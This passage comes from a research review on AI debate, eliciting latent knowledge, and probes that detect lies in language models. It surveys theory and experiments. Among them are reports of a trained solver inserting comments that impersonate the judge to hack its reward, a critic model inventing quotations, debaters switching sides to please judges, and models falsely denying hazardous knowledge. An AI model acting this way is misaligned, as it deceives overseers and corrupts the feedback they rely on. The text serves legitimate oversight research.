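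- Each variable accounts for the whole connection between the readings. To someone who knows its value, one reading gives no further information about the other.
- The person and the model agree on how likely every combination of readings is.

Under these assumptions, *H* is certain to be a function of *M* if and only if each reading alone determines *H*. The "only if" part holds because the model might use the camera reading as *M*, which satisfies both assumptions. *H* is then a function of *M* only if the camera reading alone determines *H*. The same argument applies to the scale reading.

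If *H* is whether the diamond is in the vault, this condition fails when a thief can fake the camera picture. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the case ELK is about. A particular model might still have a variable that translates into *H*, but an auditor would need other evidence that it does.

### Choosing a reporter by how it works

Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues look for differences in how they compute them. Developers could then penalise whatever is typical of the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because only the direct translator distinguishes a real diamond from a faked picture. Each idea has a counterexample:

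| What training would penalise | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. | If the predictor's picture of the world is far more detailed than ours, translating it may be more complex still. |
| **Computing time** | The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. | Simulating a person may be quick in the training cases, and searching a huge predictor may be slow. |
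| **Waiting for the final video** | The predictor may work out that a theft has happened before it works out what the camera will show. | A thief may disable the camera first. It is then settled that people will see a diamond before it is settled whether the theft succeeds. |
| **Inconsistency between cases** | The human simulator may report tampering in one case and not in another that is almost identical. | A reporter may learn to give answers that pass every check people can make. |
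| **Answers that vary little** | The direct translator's answers depend on more of what the predictor knows. | A reporter can vary its answers at random. |

These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can imagine a plausible failure, because they fear that methods suited to today's models will stop working without warning as models improve. Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a solution meeting this standard is possible.

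They also say that, if they had to act without one, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. An auditor of debates could do the same with several probes. This works only if at least one probe tracks the debater's belief, and the probes' false alarms would also add up.

### Two proposals for combining debate with internal checks

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes debate with transparency tools, in which a model learns to win debates against a copy of itself before a human judge. Each debater can question earlier versions of its opponent and inspect their internals, and it can win by showing the judge evidence of deception. Hubinger doubts that developers could find a suitable rule against deception, because the second debater has to defend an answer it thinks is less likely,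 which means making arguments it doesn't believe. The debaters would also need practice at catching deception, which seems to require training the kind of deceptive models that developers want to avoid.

The deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, suggests a simpler combination in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). Applied to a debate, it would work like this:

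1. The debate ends and the judge accepts an answer.
2. An auditor asks the winning debater whether it answered everything as it believes the user would expect if the user had full information.
3. The auditor fills in "yes" as the debater's reply, whatever the debater would have said.
4. The model processes this text, and a lie detector classifies the "yes" from the model's activations.

If the "yes" registers as a lie, the debater may have held something back. Because the question is so general, the auditor doesn't have to guess what the debater is hiding. "Yes" would be false for a debater that kept quiet about a fault in the code, and might also be false for one that chose true but misleading evidence, provided it knows the user would object.

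The FAR.AI team argues that strategic deception probably leaves traces that a detector can find. A model might learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth in order to deceive only when it won't get caught and to keep its story consistent across many situations.

This is difficult because the model didn't produce the "yes". The FAR.AI team calls detection on a model's own statements "on-policy" and detection on supplied statements "off-policy", and considers it an open question whether off-policy detectors are practical. A lie, as defined earlier, involves an intention to mislead, and a model has no such intention behind a word someone else wrote for it. The detector would have to respond to the model's view that the "yes" is false, and not merely to the model having assigned the word a low probability.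 The two reporters also remain a problem, since a detector might learn to flag only the answers that a user without full information would object to.

When debaters are assigned sides, the auditor would instead have to ask whether the accepted answer is true, because "yes" to the original question would be false for any debater told to defend a false answer.

### A probe that learns without labels

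All the trained reporters so far depend on human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each text. Because one text always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", a probe might learn this difference instead of the truth. To remove the difference, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

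A probe then gives each text a number between 0 and 1. Call these *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. If they are probabilities of being true, they must add up to 1, so *p*⁺ should equal 1 − *p*⁻. Squaring the difference gives a penalty for any departure from this:

consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

A probe could avoid this penalty by giving every text 0.5, which would be useless. A second penalty therefore pushes the smaller of the two numbers towards zero:

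confidence loss = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The confidence loss wouldn't be enough alone, because a probe that gave every text 0 would make that loss zero. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, averaged over all questions.

Suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. If it assigned 0.5 to both, the total would be 0.25. To get the probe's answer, Burns and colleagues average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which here gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, or "yes".

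Swapping the two numbers, to 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", leaves the total at 0.05, so the loss can't determine whether a high number means true or false. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on their test questions, and suggested that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the correct reading without labels.

The probes were right more often than the models' own answers (71.2% against 67.2% on average). When misleading examples in the prompt made one model's answers less accurate, its probe stayed as accurate as before, as one would expect if the probe reads what the model knows rather than what it is about to say.

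### Why other features pass the same test

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. For instance, *h* could be 1 if the question contains the word "banana" and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its losses are

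consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0

The second is zero because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0. The probe's answer is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*. The probe therefore answers "yes" to every question that contains "banana" and "no" to every other question, and achieves the lowest possible loss. The two conditions require only that the probe treat the two texts in a pair as opposites, regardless of which one it favours.

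A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for probes with intermediate values. One can reverse any probe's answers on any set of questions by replacing *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from 0.85 to 0.15. The loss stays the same, provided that one first corrects a slight bias towards low numbers in the original formula. Every possible pattern of answers therefore has a probe with the same loss as the original.

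The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a simple probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They had a model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly.

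In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert and gave her randomly chosen opinion of whether each review was positive or negative. The probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have detected her belief itself, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Another experiment avoided this shortcut by describing a character who always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, without giving her answer to the final question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer she would have given, while two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

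A debate transcript is full of opinions, so a probe trained for consistency could easily learn which side the judge favours, which would make it another human simulator. A sensible judge's beliefs are consistent too, so consistency can't distinguish them from the model's.

Burns had argued that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and find the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. They expect future methods with additional consistency conditions to have the same problem.

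The most prominent feature in a model's activations need not be knowledge, so *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes filtering out distracting features by sorting the activations into groups and normalising each group separately. This largely removes differences caused by irrelevant words, such as whether a prompt contains "Banana" or "Shed", but it gives no reason to think that the remaining feature is the model's belief rather than a simulated person's.

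### The problem in 2026

No published method guarantees that a probe tracks a model's belief on questions that people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this problem with causal influence diagrams, which show how the variables in a model's environment affect one another, its decisions and its reward. The paper defines what it means for a model to answer honestly about variables that people can't observe. It shows that, under certain circumstances, developers can give a model an incentive to answer honestly about them by providing correct feedback during training. A debate judge can't be relied on to provide such feedback on a question the judge can't check.

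*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use imperfect feedback. It trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, makes the model's answers depend on the evaluator's quality, and then asks for the answer suited to an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will extend the pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training. Like the human simulator, however, the model might give the answer suited to a somewhat better-informed person, who would still miss what no person knows.

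The Alignment Research Center has moved away from training reporters. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether a model predicts that the picture will show a diamond for the usual reason. Researchers would first explain, from the network's inner workings, why it makes this prediction in ordinary cases. They would then flag any case where that explanation doesn't account for the prediction, such as one where a thief has faked the picture.

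An auditor could use the same idea to flag debates in which the winner defends its answer for an unusual reason, without locating the winner's belief. But an unusual reason may be an honest one. And if debaters regularly won by misleading the judge, the auditor would treat this as normal.

The method depends on explanations that nobody can yet produce for a large language model. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the attempt to find them "an ambitious bet". In 2026 ARC was running a public contest to improve its algorithms for estimating the behaviour of simple neural networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything and so have no beliefs to read.

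## Experiments that score debate against known answers and stated beliefs

In most experiments on debate, researchers pick questions with known answers, run the debates and count how often the judge is right, without examining the debaters' internals. Some researchers have also asked the debaters beforehand what they think, which makes it possible to study honesty as well as accuracy.

Results from 2023 and 2024 depended largely on what the judge could see. Debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points in the study by Michael and colleagues, where only the debaters could read the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on similar stories, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win such debates, assigning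 them the wrong answer half the time, and the training made judges more accurate. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude that some of the early benefit came from debaters passing on hidden evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

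### Debate when the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when no information is hidden from the judge. The judge, a weaker model than the debaters, sees a problem and Alice's solution. Bob, a copy of the same model as Alice, decides whether he agrees with the solution and explains why. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend something it rejects. The comparison is open consultancy, in which Alice defends her solution and Bob does not take part.

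The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a program can check every solution. The judges' score was macro-F1, which combines two measures for each of the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the relevant solutions that receive that verdict:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

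Macro-F1 averages the F1 values for "correct" and "incorrect", so it penalises a judge who accepts every solution. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 44%, because the F1 for "incorrect" is zero.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
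|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of reviewed transcripts, all with the right verdict, in which the judge itself worked through the problem.

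Debate helped when Bob was better than the unaided judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge checked what Bob said. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. This explanation fits the data, but with only five pairings it is still a hypothesis. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With simpler instructions, consultancy did better and the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

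*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case where Bob's objection corrected the judge and one where the judge wrongly dismissed it. In the first, Alice's program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The program rejected requests where *s* was below *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without Bob, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When Bob pointed out the error, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program. In the second, Bob correctly said that a program failed for the input 0. The judge drew up a table that included a special case for 0, which the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection.

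Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Bob's first message was enough, since leaving out all later replies changed at most 6% of verdicts.

The judge's ability seems to matter more than the debaters'. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that in debates about common misconceptions, more capable models did better as judges, while the debaters' success stayed constant as their capability grew.

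Because Bob could choose his position, these experiments come closer to testing honesty than those with assigned sides. Bob mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, but we can't tell from the scores whether he missed the flaw or noticed it and kept quiet. He had little reason to keep quiet, because nobody was training him to win.

### Human judges and weaker models

Many experiments use a weaker model as the judge, which is cheaper than recruiting people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether human and model judges respond to debate in the same way.

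The researchers wrote 100 questions about ten little-known technologies, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or dealt only with exploratory research. Judges gave an answer and their confidence in it, read the debate, and answered again. The human experiments had 507 participants in total, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

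Debate raised people's accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. This is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy than it may seem, because a significant change in only one group does not show that the two groups' changes differ significantly. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

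Language models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave models true or false general beliefs in their instructions. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when its assigned belief was false. A result with one model as judge may therefore not hold for another model, or for people.

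Even the human judges accepted the false statement in about 42% of debates. Nobody measured what Claude Opus 4.5 believed, so the contradiction rate (the share of accepted answers that the model disbelieves) is unknown. It was about 42% if the model knew the truth about every question, but it could have been lower or higher if the model was wrong about some.

Combining several people's judgements helped. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among individual judges in the debate and discussion groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 74% for those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate.

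A judge can also answer accurately without supervising the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered questions better than the people or the model could alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent no messages did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy improves accuracy but can't catch a model that is wrong about something the judge doesn't know. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories, where participants seldom had time to find the answer themselves.

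Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with 106 participants and 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to check. The two groups were 73% and 74% accurate, and GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

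This was a form of open consultancy, not debate, though in a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues did show some people one argument for each answer. These people were 73% accurate, not significantly different from the model's 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because they assigned the consultant its answer.

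### What training does to the debaters

None of these debaters learned from the judge's verdicts. But in the original proposal the verdict is the reward, so training may teach debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is a variant of RLHF where an AI model supplies the feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward through the judge's errors.

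Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution, and her reward was the share of eight judge votes that called it correct. In debate, Bob criticised the solution before the judge voted, and his reward was the remaining share. The same model learned both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

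Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak as training continued. Rewarding her directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. This is evidence that debate can keep answers correct under training pressure, at least in mathematics.

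One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. He often conceded early on but seldom by the end, because conceding earned him little. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. When his criticism had no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length.

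Scoring Alice's answers would not reveal this, because her accuracy can improve while Bob learns to make false claims, which he may know are false. The invented quotations are easy to spot by comparing them with Alice's text, but an invented flaw in a long proof might be harder to spot. A lie detector might be more useful on Bob's criticisms than on Alice's final answer.

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded Bob for labelling Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do this accurately. But he improved slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, so his performance in a debate can understate what he is able to work out.

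They also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and she sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. With training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had acquired such a goal in training might not abandon it as easily. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's answers became more accurate but Bob increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms.

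### Debaters whose beliefs researchers measured first

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater that defends a false answer isn't lying if it believes that answer. They therefore used questions with no agreed answer and measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates.

They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. One asks whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The experiment had four stages:

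1. Each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered every question five times. Carro and colleagues took its most common answer as its belief.
2. The models answered reworded versions of the questions. If any of the four changed its answer, Carro and colleagues dropped the question, which left 145.
3. A model learned that it would have to persuade a judge, read a description of that judge and chose which side to defend. The description always suggested that the judge would disagree with the model's belief.
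4. The models debated in three rounds of about 200 words per turn, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winning side.

In the third stage, models often abandoned their stated belief. For example, one model put duty ahead of retribution and then had to persuade a judge described as vindictive and in favor of vigilante justice. All four models rarely switched sides when they had no description of the judge, and switched much more often when they had one like this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy than in debate, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Facing an opponent who could expose the switch therefore didn't reliably discourage it.

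Letting debaters choose their sides is therefore not enough to make them honest. Alice may choose to defend an answer that contradicts her stated belief because the judge wants to hear it. If she wins, the judge accepts that answer, even though nobody told her to argue against her belief. A debater's choice of side is also a poor measure of what she believes when she knows what the judge thinks.

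The experiment can't show whether pandering works, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and never played the character in the description. Even when a model switched sides to please a judge described as vindictive, the actual judge was neutral.

To find out whether belief makes a debater more persuasive, Carro and colleagues had every pair of models debate each question twice, swapping sides. In the main version, both debaters wrote at the same time, and the judge read each debate in both orders. The results gave each model an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

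1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

The best model, o3, had a rating of 111, and the worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had −88. The formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and o3 won 80% of the time.

Carro and colleagues then treated each model as two players, one defending its stated belief and one opposing it. All four models had a higher rating and won more often in consultancy when they defended their belief. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim behind debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

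The judge's own views are another possible explanation. When the same question came up in several debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it, so it probably had its own view on many questions. The debaters' views also overlapped. For instance, all four put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise whenever the two conflicted. If the judge shared these views, the side that debaters believed in would win more often even if they argued equally well for both.

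Swapping sides makes the comparison between two models fair, but it doesn't separate the effect of a model's belief from the judge's preference for one answer, because the model believes the same answer whichever side it argues. A better test would use questions on which two models disagree. Researchers could have both models defend the same answer against the same opponent and see whether the one that believes it wins more often. The judge's preference would then affect both models equally.

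Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one supporting the model's belief and one opposing it. GPT-5 more often found the argument against the belief clearer, more relevant and better supported. They suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments because it takes effort, as it does in people, but they doubt that this applies to language models. An unpopular position may simply need a more careful defence. Either way, a judge can't assume that the better-written argument is the one the model believes.

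### Asking a model what it believes, and reading its activations

Carro and colleagues describe their measure of belief as relatively weak. Asking a model what it believes is a weaker standard than a reliable reading of its activations, partly because a model that gives the same false answer every time passes as honest. If debaters hid what they knew both when asked beforehand and in the debate, the measured contradiction rate would be zero.

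The prompts also told the models to take a clear position and not stay neutral, which can make a model appear to hold a belief it doesn't have. A model with no settled view might still give the same answer five times because of a response bias. Dropping questions that got inconsistent answers helps, but it removed more than half of the questions, and the rest were probably the ones models most easily answer consistently. Results from debates about them may not carry over to harder questions.

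Carro and colleagues asked debaters for their beliefs before the debate, but a debater's beliefs might change after it reads its opponent's argument. By the last round, the debater could be defending a position it no longer holds or one it has come to believe. An auditor with access to activations could test whether the debater believes each statement at the time it makes it.

But these advantages depend on the probe tracking the model's belief, and asking the model has advantages too. Carro and colleagues studied four commercial models whose activations outside researchers can't normally read. Their questions had no correct answers to use as labels for a probe, and a probe trained on factual statements might not work on moral ones. A stated answer is also easier to interpret than a probe's score.

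When a question is neutral and the model has no reason to lie, a consistent answer may be the best available evidence of what it believes, so researchers can use such answers to test a probe. If the probe disagrees with the answers, they need other evidence to decide which is wrong, because the probe might have detected a hidden belief or made an error. Asking the model is therefore more useful for calibrating a probe on neutral questions, and activations matter most when the model has something to gain from lying.

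### Probes inside a debate

Searches of arXiv preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that applies a probe to debaters or shows a probe's output to a debate judge. The searches did not cover online forums or company websites, where researchers might have published one.

*Latent Debate* (2025) treats conflicting signals inside a single model as arguments for and against a statement, and uses them to reproduce the model's true-or-false answers. Across three models and six datasets, the method often matched the model's answers, but it had no significant advantage over simpler methods such as probing each layer. Despite its title, the paper doesn't test debate as an oversight protocol, because its setup has no debaters with opposing interests and no judge for them to mislead.

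In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues worked with the judges' activations during debates, but not the debaters'. The judges were three small open models, and the researchers altered both their activations and their instructions to give them a true or false general belief. This changed the judges' starting beliefs, and debate didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of the three. The experiment shows that researchers can intervene inside one participant in a debate, but it doesn't test whether the debaters were honest.

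The missing experiment could start from the 145 questions about moral and other opinions. Researchers would need debaters with open weights, and would first measure each model's beliefs by asking it. They could then record the model's activations while it defended each side, and test whether a probe trained on other material can identify the side the model says it believes. The probe might merely recognise popular opinions, so the most informative questions would again be those on which the models disagree. If the probe flagged an argument from a model that rejected it, but not the same argument from a model that accepted it, the wording alone could not explain the result.

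## Experiments on lie detectors, and whether they can be validated

Researchers have developed lie detectors mostly outside debate, using models that answer questions, play characters or hide a secret. An auditor checking a debate would have to use one of these detectors. Whether it would work there depends on what it learned in training and on whether the statements used to test it were really lies.

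### How to train a probe

Later studies often compare their detectors with a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute. Training works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers collect short statements of fact. The model processes each statement after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to deceive.
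2. They cut off the last five words of each statement and record the activations at the last five tokens that remain.
3. They pick one layer of the model and use only the activations from that layer.
4. They fit a formula that gives high scores to the deceptive examples and low scores to the honest ones.
5. To judge a new answer, they average the scores of its tokens, leaving out any private reasoning.
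6. They set the threshold so that 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests exceed it.

The formula in step 4 usually comes from logistic regression. This method starts from the score σ(*w* · *x* + *b*) described earlier and adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average of

loss = −log(score) for a deceptive example

loss = −log(1 − score) for an honest example

A deceptive example with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones, and scores new text by how far its activations lie in the resulting direction.

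Each layer of Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model used in many of these studies, produces 8,192 numbers per token. With fewer training examples than that, many different choices of *w* separate the examples perfectly, and nothing in the training data shows which of them will work on other lies.

Because the model processes the same words under both instructions, the probe can't succeed by recognising the words. But the instructions differ, so the probe might learn to detect that someone told the model to deceive. This could matter a lot in a debate, because debaters also act on instructions.

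### From a score to a detection rate

A detector's true positive rate is the share of lies that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags by mistake. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) ÷ 2

A detector that flags everything or nothing has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Another common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing gives 0.5.

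AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is. Suppose honest statements in a debate score between 0.1 and 0.3, lies score between 0.4 and 0.5, and the threshold, which was set using ordinary requests, is 0.6. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the detector never flags a lie. To choose a better threshold, an auditor would need labelled examples from debates to learn how honest statements score there.

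Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on several scenarios, including role-playing and the insider-trading scenario mentioned earlier. They reported that it detected at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold for flagging an answer from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of first averaging the scores within each answer. The corrected threshold is stricter, and with it the probe detects 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing test instead of 96%.

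Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that thresholds are unstable, since a small change such as using a different layer can greatly change how many lies the probe catches. Their work also suggests that a probe may respond to scenarios that involve deception rather than to deception itself. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues mention the same weakness in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026).

### Lies unlike the training examples

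In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether probes transfer. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it calls 21 + 35 = 66 true.

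The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, which resembles using a probe on questions that people can't check. They measured success by

gap recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

where all the terms are AUROCs. The floor is the result of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's role. These averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.79, while the label-free consistency method of Burns and colleagues recovered 54%.

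Probes on middle layers transferred more predictably than probes on late ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose probe has at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. Their results suggest that a model can keep a usable record of the right answer while it gives a wrong one. However, their models erred whenever they saw the name Bob, which is different from trying to mislead someone.

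*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers more varied lies. The four open models under test wrote all 72,863 of its lies and honest responses. Some models lied because the prompt told them to, and others hid insider trading or gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects. Fine-tuned models denied knowing the user's gender. On most of the seven datasets, probes trained on paired instructions had a balanced accuracy near 50% when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

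In the hardest dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. Earlier tests showed that it does, but it usually lies and says it doesn't. The standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A probe on the model's middle layer ranked the answers well, but at the usual threshold it flagged none of the lies.

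Kretschmar and colleagues also tried a follow-up question, similar to the one FAR.AI suggests for oversight. They asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in "No" as its reply, and applied the probe to that word. The probe still failed to detect the false claims of ignorance.

Al Zami and colleagues looked for a better detector by having models play deceptive and honest characters and comparing the average activations. On the claims of ignorance, however, the resulting detector mostly responded to the wording. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

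To remove this clue, the researchers compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." Llama had given this reply falsely 78 times and truthfully 112 times. On two of the four models, the main detectors based on characters did no better than randomly chosen directions. The researchers then built another detector from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question, so the detector couldn't rely on differences in wording. It distinguished false denials from identical true ones on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

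Tests on debaters could compare identical statements in the same way, but the comparison by Al Zami and colleagues is imperfect because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. In their test, with thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### What activations add to reading the text

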